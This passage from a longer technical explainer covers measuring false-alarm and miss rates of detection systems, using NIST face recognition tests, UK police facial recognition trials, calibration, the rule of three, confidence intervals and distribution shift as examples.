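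Later work found that some apparent model errors were actually errors in the labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake that some of the best models made on ImageNet and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the answers to yes-or-no questions that Li and colleagues had built from an older collection of labelled photographs. They found that about 9% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with about 2% of the "no" labels, and that correcting them changed the ranking of the models.

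Wrong labels in a test set limit the lowest false-positive rate a test can measure. Suppose a test has 100,000 pictures labelled harmless, but 100 of them show a gun. A perfect detector would flag those 100, and the tester would record a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector that missed half of the guns but made no false alarms would get 0.05% and look better than the perfect one. Nobody could use this test to establish a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

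A tester can remove most of the inflation that mislabelled pictures cause in the measured false-positive rate without relabelling everything. A good system flags few harmless pictures, so reviewers can recheck every flagged picture that was labelled harmless, ideally mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which the system flagged. This corrects the number of false positives, and a few guns left among the other pictures barely change the total number of harmless ones. Rechecking improves the sensitivity estimate much less, because a gun that both the reviewers and the system missed stays labelled as harmless.

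Mislabeled records and unsuitable images can both inflate measured error rates, and NIST has found both in its face recognition tests. *Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026), describes a test with 12 million police photographs in which some pairs of supposedly different people scored as high as true matches. Some of these pairs were one person listed under two identities, so a correct match counted as a false positive. Others were twins or siblings. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that changing how the test handled unsuitable images, including tattoos, T-shirts and photographs on walls, lowered the miss rate of every algorithm.

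### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's tests are a good model for other warning systems. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not release, so the developers cannot tune the software to the test pictures. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the procedure for searches, in which the software compares one face with a gallery of stored photographs.

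NIST runs two kinds of search and keeps the results apart:

- In the first, the person is in the gallery. The false-negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of these searches that fail to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. It equals one minus the sensitivity.
- In the second, the person is not in the gallery. The false-positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of these searches that return anyone at all with a score at or above the threshold. It is the false-positive rate, with one search as the decision unit.

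Developers use different scales for their scores, so comparing systems at the same numerical threshold would be meaningless. One scale may run from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000, and a developer's scale can change with a new version. NIST's rankings avoid this problem by fixing the false-positive rate, often at 0.003, and comparing the resulting miss rates.

NIST also publishes a second kind of score, for police investigations, in which the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the person is not in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, so the FPIR is 100% by design. Investigators are supposed to reject the wrong faces, so a high score in this mode is not evidence that a program could run an alarm.

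### The effect of the watchlist and the picture

If a program compares a face with each gallery entry separately, the exact formula is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N,

where N is the number of entries and the false match rate is the chance that one comparison of two different people scores above the threshold. The term in brackets is the chance of getting one comparison right. Raising it to the power N gives the chance of getting all of them right, if the comparisons are independent. For small rates, the result is close to N times the false match rate.

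NIST gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff can expect five false alerts.

The formula also makes NIST's setting easier to compare with police use. NIST's largest gallery holds 12 million people, while the Metropolitan Police's lists hold about 15,000 to 19,000. Scaling an FPIR of 0.003 down from 12 million entries to 16,000 gives 4 false alerts per million faces, close to the force's 3.2. Without scaling, 0.003 would have meant about 9,400 false alerts in a year instead of ten. The scaled rate is this close partly by luck, because the force uses its own threshold and films people in the street. The formula also fails for some programs, which adjust their scores to the gallery or search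 it in another way, and whose FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A buyer has to ask which kind a product is, or test it with a list of the planned length.

Picture quality matters as much as the length of the list. In an earlier edition of their report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) attribute the low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people. According to NIST (2019), for at least 5% of images, the search often finds the right person but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A threshold high enough to stop false alarms will also reject those true matches.

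Poor pictures can cause false alarms too. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high match score against a stranger's. Age also has a large effect. Searches with a 2024 program from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60.

### The latest face recognition results

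The best programs miss very few people in good photographs. In NIST's results of July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15% of people at an FPIR of 0.001, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The article also expresses this as 99.85% correct identification, which applies only to searches for people who are in the gallery, and almost no one who passes a watchlist camera is in its gallery.

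More recent announcements contain fewer usable numbers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including the one with 12 million people. The company also reported a cut of more than 40% in identification errors on visa and border photographs compared with its 2025 entry, but it gave neither error rate. If the comparison follows NIST's usual method of holding the false-positive rate fixed, the improvement is only in misses.

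NIST also tests one-to-one comparison, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update reports that in results from March 2026, a more ordinary product, from Iris ID, failed to match 1.08% of true pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. That put it 112th among more than 350 programs. By the formula above, the same false match rate with a watchlist of 16,000 would produce a false alert for about one passer-by in 63. A police force would have to raise the threshold, and the software would then miss more people.

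### Error rates by subgroup

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of people. A camera system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it cannot adjust it for each person. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to images of different people from one group, that group will have more false alarms.

NIST measures how false-match rates differ between groups using border and visa photographs of people from four regions of birth. Region of birth stands in for ethnicity, which its records do not include. The gallery holds about 350,000 people. At one fixed threshold, one program falsely matched 1 in 16 East Asian women but about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men, an 80-fold difference.

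Part of that 80-fold gap came from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 Eastern European men. Most false matches pair people of the same sex and region, so the women had about 5.5 times as many chances of a false match. Dividing 80 by 5.5 leaves a gap of about 15-fold per comparison, which reflects the software itself. Other programs have much smaller gaps. For one of them, no group's false-positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

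Error rates for broad groups can hide further differences within them. In NIST's one-to-one tests of another program, about 1 in 72 comparisons between different Nigerian women over 65 produced a false match. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, the figure was about 1 in 16,000 at the same threshold.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives and misses have different causes. Misses often come from bad photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better lighting and camera placement can reduce them. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, often because the developer trained the software on too few faces from some groups, so better cameras will not correct the difference. NIST therefore advises buyers to test the software before use and to choose a threshold that suits the group with the highest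 false-positive rate.

British tests have also produced different results for different products. According to POST, a National Physical Laboratory analysis in 2023 found no difference in performance between population groups. In 2025 tests of one police system, the false-positive rate was highest among Black women, at 9.9% with a threshold of 0.8. Results for one product at one threshold do not carry over to another product or threshold.

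### The ten false alerts in London

Eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. According to the BBC, the force described any imbalance as "not statistically significant" in its report on that year and pointed out that the number of cases was very small. In response, Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black.

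The 80% is the share of false alerts that involved Black people, not a false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of Black people who walked past the cameras and were not on the watchlist. Nobody recorded that number, and it cannot be recovered because the system immediately deletes the face data of people it does not match. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on that number. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if everyone faced the same risk of a false alert.

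| Black share of people scanned | Black false-positive rate, as a multiple of the rate for others | Chance of eight or more if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 26 | 4 in a million |
| 40% | 6 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 2.7 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 68% |

The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. That share is probably too low, because the police did not place the cameras evenly across the city. Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the 2024 deployments took place in areas with a higher-than-average Black population, including Thornton Heath (40%), Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%).

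By the usual 5% standard, the imbalance is statistically significant if fewer than about 44% of the people scanned were Black. The force's statement holds only if the Black share of those scanned was higher than in any of those three areas. That seems unlikely for the whole year, though it is possible because passers-by differ from residents and the force also used other locations. The count is therefore fairly good evidence that Black passers-by faced a higher risk. The force is right that ten cases are too few to show how much higher the risk was, and the next section explains how many are needed.

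Even a count of passers-by would not show whether the software was at fault. NIST gives the example of an imaginary gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, searched by software that is much worse at telling women apart. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery walk past, about 200 women and 8 men get a false match. The make-up of the list can have a similar effect even if every comparison is equally accurate. If Black people are over-represented on a police watchlist, each Black passer-by is compared with more similar faces and so has more chances of a false match.

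To separate these causes, the force could test the software and the list by running a large set of photographs of volunteers from each group against a real watchlist, without putting anyone at risk of being stopped. NIST recommends such offline searches because they can produce enough cases to measure. Observers could also supply the missing denominator by estimating the ethnic mix of the crowd at a sample of future deployments.

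### Calibration

Many classifiers attach a percentage to each alarm, such as "gun, 90%". A classifier is calibrated if these percentages match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the pictures marked "gun, 90%" contain a gun. But NIST warns that face recognition scores are not probabilities, so a similarity of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match.

To measure calibration, the tester groups the test pictures by the probability the system gave and counts the real events in each group. The table shows this for an imaginary gun detector tested on 5,000 pictures with a gun and 5,000 without. The last column shows what the same percentages would mean at a site where one picture in 1,000 contains a gun.

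| Stated probability | Test pictures | With a gun | Share with a gun in the test | Share with a gun at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 420 | 10.5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,020 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 3,560 | 89% | 0.8% |

The stated and observed figures almost agree in the test. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of pictures in each group. Here it is 0.8 percentage points, which is very good.

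Neither the software nor the appearance of the guns has changed at the site, so the detector still gives a 90% score to 71.2% of pictures with a gun and 8.8% of those without. But a million pictures from the site contain only 1,000 guns, so the 90% group holds 712 pictures with a gun and 87,912 without. Only 0.8% of the pictures in that group show a gun. The expected calibration error has risen from 0.8 to about 25 percentage points.

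An evaluator who knows both base rates can correct the percentage with odds:

corrected odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds at the site / base-rate odds in the training data).

A stated probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If half of the training pictures contained a gun, the base-rate odds were 1 to 1 in training, compared with 1 to 999 at the site. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. The table gives 0.8% because the detector was right only 89% of the time in its 90% group. The correction assumes that the detector was already calibrated, and that guns and harmless scenes look the same at the site as in training, which is often untrue.

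Many classifiers are poorly calibrated even on familiar data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that image classifiers of that time were usually overconfident. Dividing the raw scores by a single number, fitted on separate pictures, removed most of the calibration error. As with the court risk scores in the previous section, such rescaling cannot make the classifier better at telling guns from umbrellas.

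Good calibration alone is also easy to achieve. At the site in the example, a program that gave every picture a 0.1% chance of containing a gun would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose which pictures to check.

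## How much testing a very low false-alarm rate requires

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate well above zero. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 99.9% chance of classifying any one harmless case correctly, so its chance of classifying 1,000 of them without a false alarm is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

### The rule of three

A tester can turn a perfect score into an upper limit on the true rate. If the false-positive rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

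(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. This statement differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of "confidence" have very different meanings, although people use both the same way when making decisions.

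To show that a false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent harmless cases without a false alarm. The same rule applies to time, so to show a rate below one false alarm a century, one system has to run for about 300 years without a false alarm, or 300 identical systems have to do so for a year. Ten years without a false alarm at one site show only that false alarms occur less often than about once every three years.

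A system that only just meets the target, with a true rate of exactly one in a million, has a 95% chance of failing a test that allows no false alarms in three million cases. A system with a rate of one in ten million still fails about a quarter of the time. A tester can allow for a few false alarms by planning a larger test. Allowing one takes about 4.7 million cases, allowing two takes 6.3 million, and allowing ten takes 17 million. The tester has to fix these numbers in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good raises the chance of a false claim above 5%.

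### The Holyhead trial

In November 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried live face recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Its table of results, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), lists eight deployments with a total of 7,512 faces. The system raised two alerts, both correct. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* treated the absence of false alerts as more important than the one arrest.

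The upper limit on the false-positive rate in the Holyhead trial is about 0.04% by the rule of three. At that rate, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 1,250 false alerts among the three million faces it scanned in London in a year, but it had ten. The Holyhead trial was too small to distinguish between rates this low. A system with London's measured rate would have had a 98% chance of producing no false alerts at Holyhead. The chance would have been 79% at ten times that rate and 9% at a hundred times.

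The trial was large enough to test its own target, a false-alert rate of 0.1% according to Biometric Update. Scanning about 3,000 faces without a false alert would have been enough to show that the trial met it. But the watchlists held only 1,942 to 4,868 people. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, the upper limit on the false-alert rate for a list as long as London's is about four times as high, or 0.16%.

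By April 2026 the Home Office had scanned more than 10,000 faces and still had only two alerts, according to The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026). That lowers the upper limit on the false-alert rate to 0.03%. To lower it to the rate measured in London, the Home Office would need to scan about 940,000 faces without a false alert. The November trial cost £50,000, so at the same cost per face, scanning that many would cost about £6 million.

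### Intervals for small counts

When a test does produce false alarms, the tester can calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates that the result leaves plausible. The number of rare, independent errors follows a Poisson distribution. If a test should produce m false alarms on average, the chance of exactly k is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of m that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed. The upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. Dividing both values by the number of harmless cases gives the interval for the rate. For tests with few cases, the same method works with the binomial distribution.

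| False alarms counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row has 3.7 instead of the rule of three's 3.0 because this interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

Three police trials show how wide the intervals are in practice.

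| | False alerts | Faces scanned | False alerts per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London stations | 1 | about 500,000 | 2.0 | 0.05 to 11 |
| London streets | 10 | 3,147,436 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Western Australia | 9 | 1,380,882 | 6.5 | 3.0 to 12 |

The interval for London's streets lies inside the one for its stations, so the counts are no evidence that either system made more mistakes per face than the other. With one false alert in 500,000, the true rate could be forty times lower or five times higher than the measured one.

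The measured rate in Western Australia is twice that on London's streets. Their intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant, so a direct comparison is better. The Australian police scanned 30% of the faces in these two trials and had 9 of the 19 false alerts. If both systems had the same rate, the Australian police would have nine or more of the 19 about 9% of the time, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

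The same arithmetic shows how many false alerts it would take to measure a difference between groups. By the BBC's count, eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. If Black people made up 40% of those scanned, the sixfold difference in false-positive rates calculated earlier has a 95% interval of 1.2 to 58 times. With 100 false alerts in the same proportions, the interval would be 3.6 to 10 times. At ten false alerts a year, the police would need a decade to collect 100.

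### Frames, scenes and days

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces three million frames in 33 hours, but if it films an empty corridor, the frames are all nearly the same picture. Finding no false alarms among them would not show that the classifier's false-positive rate is below one in a million.

Errors cluster in other kinds of software too. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe how a program's inputs can drift into a region that the program handles badly and stay there for a while. For a camera, that region might be images of low sun on a wet floor.

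Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene and r is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same scene. Suppose that three million frames show 30,000 pedestrians for 100 frames each. If r is 0, all three million frames count. If r is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 275,000, and if r is 0.5, it is about 59,000. If all the frames of a pedestrian are right or wrong together, it is 30,000.

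A test without false alarms provides no errors from which to estimate r, so the safe course is to count pedestrians rather than frames. If the system flagged none of the 30,000 pedestrians, the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 per pedestrian, regardless of the correlation between frames.

Pedestrians can also be too small a unit to count. At a school, 1,000 pupils who walk past a camera on 200 days make 200,000 passes, but the pupils are the same each day and so are most of their bags. A tester can instead count whole days or whole sites. The eight deployments at Holyhead produced no false alerts, so the exact upper limit on the share of deployments with a false alert is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. (The rule of three gives 37.5%, but it is inaccurate with so few cases.) All eight took place in one month at one port, and more faces from the same days would not show how the system performs at another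 port or in summer.

If the test produced false alarms, the tester can use a method called the bootstrap to find an interval for the false-positive rate that accounts for variation between days. The tester draws whole days at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many days as the record. The middle 95% of the false-positive rates from several thousand such samples is the interval. The method needs a few dozen days of data and more than a handful of false alarms.

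According to Bot Mutiny, the 100 Australian deployments took place at 43 locations. The interval in the table is about right if the nine false alerts were scattered among those locations, but too narrow if most came from one place, such as a badly lit square. In that case, most other locations had a much lower rate than the average. The published total does not show how the alerts were distributed, so a buyer should ask for counts by day and site.

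### Sensitivity from a handful of events

Real events are scarce, which limits how precisely a tester can estimate sensitivity. If a system detects all of n independent events, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n).

| Events, all detected | Lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If a vendor's software has been tested on only one gun and detected it, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 5%. If a system detected nine of ten events, the lower limit is 61%.

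Staged events can fill much of this gap. A sensitivity of 95% is good enough for most purposes, and 59 independent events can show it, while showing a false-positive rate of one in a million takes three million harmless cases. But the staged events have to differ from one another. Sixty walks by three actors with two replica guns on one afternoon provide much less evidence than sixty independent trials. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of face recognition, the number of different faces (401) mattered more than the number of passes (4,000).

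Simulation can add variety cheaply. A tester can paste pictures of guns into real footage at many angles, distances and light levels, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to test screeners. Staged and simulated tests both measure sensitivity to the events the tester imagined. A real attacker may keep the gun under a coat until the last moment, so these tests are more likely to overstate sensitivity than to understate it.

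A few staged events also belong in any long test for false alarms. An unplugged camera would pass a 300-year test without difficulty.

### Rates too low to test

The lowest failure rates would take too long to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, showed this for aircraft control software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the highest failure probability allowed is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, software at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours on average. With one copy under test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

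Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, but the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

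Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t years without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another s years without one at t / (t + s). Ten years without a failure therefore give an even chance of ten more, and about a 9% chance of another hundred.

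How far this argument applies to an image-based alarm depends on how many copies are in use. A company with 7,000 similar cameras collects 7,000 camera-years of data every year, enough to tell whether they average less than one false alarm per camera per century. The operator of a one-of-a-kind system collects only one year of data in that time, which is too little to establish such a low rate.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the 1993 argument, which concerns extremely low rates. Anyone who wants to quantify such low rates has to add an assumption to the test results, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they add.

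### Faster and harder tests

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day in use but each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to their standard would take about 1.3 years. They expected this to rarely help, because control software usually receives many inputs a second and someone has to decide whether each answer was right.

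Image alarms suit the method better. A computer can process recorded video faster than real time. In harmless footage every alarm is false, so nobody has to check the other answers. At a hundred times normal speed, 36 computers could process 300 years of video in a month. The difficult part is recording 300 years of video with enough variety to count as 300 years of testing.

Testers can also make errors more frequent by a known factor. The National Physical Laboratory did this with its long watchlist, which had roughly eleven times as many entries as a London police list. Its 4,000 passes involved as many comparisons as 45,000 passes would have with a list of 16,000. The method works only for software whose false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list.

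A tester can also concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose rainy nights make up 1% of the minutes at a site. If the system raises no false alarms in 30,000 independent rainy minutes, the upper limit for such minutes is 1 in 10,000, so they add at most one in a million to the overall rate. But the other 99% of minutes still need a test of about three million cases, unless the tester assumes that they cause almost no false alarms, in which case the result depends mostly on that assumption. Importance sampling, a refinement that draws hard cases more often and gives each one less weight, has the same weakness. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically require detailed data, fully specified prior beliefs or a validated simulation.

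### Extrapolating from high scores

A classifier's scores contain more information than its alarms. If the threshold is 0.64 and the highest score among 10,000 harmless scenes is 0.55, the system seems safer than if the highest score is 0.63, although neither test produced a false alarm. Extreme-value methods use this information. The tester picks a level u below the threshold, fits a curve to the scores above it, and extends the curve to the threshold t. The standard curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

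chance of exceeding t = chance of exceeding u × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the high scores and ξ describes how slowly the tail of the curve dies away.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 harmless scenes score above u = 0.50, and σ is 0.02. At a threshold of 0.64, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 110,000 if ξ is 0, which makes the curve exponential. The rate is about 1 in 20,000 if ξ is 0.1 and about 1 in 17 million if ξ is −0.1. With 100 scores above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these rates is right.

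The method also assumes that the highest scores have the same causes as other high scores. A curve fitted to scores from pairs of unrelated people would not have predicted the high scores of twins and siblings in NIST's tests. Similarly, a gun detector's scores for shadows and umbrellas are little help in predicting how it will score a realistic toy gun.

### Adding evidence from before the test

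Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developer built it or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the test results, but they normally need a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few people can fully justify their choice of prior, and when a test produces no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

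Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below the developers' goal". The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement and reports the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a test without failures, the worst case puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal g and the other 10% just above the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. With a prior confidence of c, the confidence after n cases without an error is

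c(1 − g)^n / (c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a company's cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

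For an alarm with a limit of one in a million and a goal of one in a hundred million, the formula gives about 750,000 harmless cases at 90% prior confidence and 5.2 million at 10%. Any reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence, which is hard to justify for an image classifier. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means, but a gun detector made of one large neural network has none. With this method, no amount of testing can support a claim below the goal. If failures occur, the method can also require far more testing than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation.

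The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Salako and Zhao allowed for some doubt about that assumption and found that a long run without errors can eventually reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is 75% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls, because a very long perfect record could also come from a bad system that has processed only easy cases or whose errors nobody noticed. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than no failures would.

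Salako and Muhammad extended the method in 2026 to classifiers with two kinds of error, and found that it can mislead an assessor whose records do not separate false positives from misses. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, while one who knows only that an error occurred would ask for roughly a thousandth of that. The smaller number is too few, because the earlier confidence in a low total error rate might have rested on a belief that this kind of error almost never happens.

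Some reliability researchers avoid the problem by starting with a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this argument applies to aircraft. A new type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights, but test pilots fly only about a thousand before approval. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when the fleet is small. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. A school could similarly let an alarm alert one trained person at first, and attach more serious consequences to it only as its record grows. Each stage goes beyond what the evidence so far strictly supports, so this approach works only where an early failure is tolerable.

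Test evidence also loses value when a system moves to a new setting. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company has driven its 69 million miles in one city and wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than it drove in the first city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also finds that evidence from the old setting helps only up to a point. After 200 test scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence in the safety claim was 84%. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raised it to 90%, where it levelled off.

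## Testing under unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

An error rate measured in a test applies only to similar conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Some shifts are accidental, as when fog settles on a site that the developers filmed in sunshine, while others are caused deliberately by someone who wants the system to fail.

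### Kinds of distribution shift

In a covariate shift, the images change but their correct labels stay the same, so a gun seen in fog should still be labelled a gun. New weather, lighting, cameras and places all cause this kind of shift. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors at railway crossings, reports that fog reduces contrast, puts halos around lamps, scatters light back into the camera at night and leaves moisture on the lens.

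In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) name covariate shift and semantic shift as the two common types in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a semantic shift, the camera records a kind of object that was absent from the training pictures.

Classes can also become more or less common while their members look the same as before. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this label shift. As in the earlier examples, it changes precision but not the error rates.

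Error rates do change when the mix of images within one class changes. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set the thresholds of two detectors so that each missed about 5% of the images with fire or smoke. Both missed fewer than 1% of the images with both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those with only smoke. At a site where most fires begin by smouldering, the early miss rate would be closer to 8% than 5%.

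### How one uncommon condition can dominate the total

The overall false-positive rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. In an invented example, a school has 50 cameras that each make one judgement per minute. The classifier wrongly flags one in a million ordinary minutes and one in a thousand foggy minutes, and fog is present 1% of the time.

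| Condition | Harmless minutes a year | False-positive rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 26 |
| Fog | 262,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 263 |
| All | 26.3 million | 1 in 91,000 | 289 |

Fog accounts for 91% of the false alarms. They also arrive together, at about three an hour whenever it is foggy.

A test on clear days would not reveal this problem, and a random sample could easily miss it. A test of 30,000 independent minutes drawn at random from the whole year would have a 72% chance of producing no false alarms. A test of 3,000 independent foggy minutes would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

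Fog can cause false alarms in practice. The harmless images that one of Sandireddy's detectors scored highest included a foggy woodland, a cloudy mountain view and a glowing bedroom lamp. A change of place can have an even larger effect. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) describes tests of detectors for finding missing people in forests. GLIP, a general-purpose detector, reported about 21 people per image where there were none. Adapting it to the task cut that number to about a ninth.

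### Experiments with new pictures

In the best-known experiment, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid people on the same online marketplace to check the labels. Most models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

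Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower because the new pictures were slightly harder. If the cause had been developers' years of tuning to the original test, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A small difference in how people select test pictures can therefore greatly change the measured error rate.

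Larger changes reduced accuracy more. ObjectNet, another test from 2019, showed objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points.

Current models have trained on so much of the web that many older tests no longer contain anything unfamiliar to them. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced harder distortions for this reason. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) generated new pictures automatically. A language model added an odd but possible detail to a caption, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. An image generator drew the scene, and a separate detector checked that the named object was still there. The program kept the picture that most confused a weak model, added another detail and repeated the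 process. After up to three rounds, stronger models lost about 45% of their accuracy at naming the object. Multimodal models lost about 23% of their accuracy at answering questions about such pictures.

Plain generated images lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so the artificial look of the pictures did not cause the failures. Models trained to resist distortions did no better than ordinary ones. Because the test searched for failures, it shows that they exist but not how often they would occur with a real camera. Some of the labels were also wrong. When people checked 699 images, about one in six of those the detector had accepted did not show the object.

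### Experiments with weather and fixed cameras

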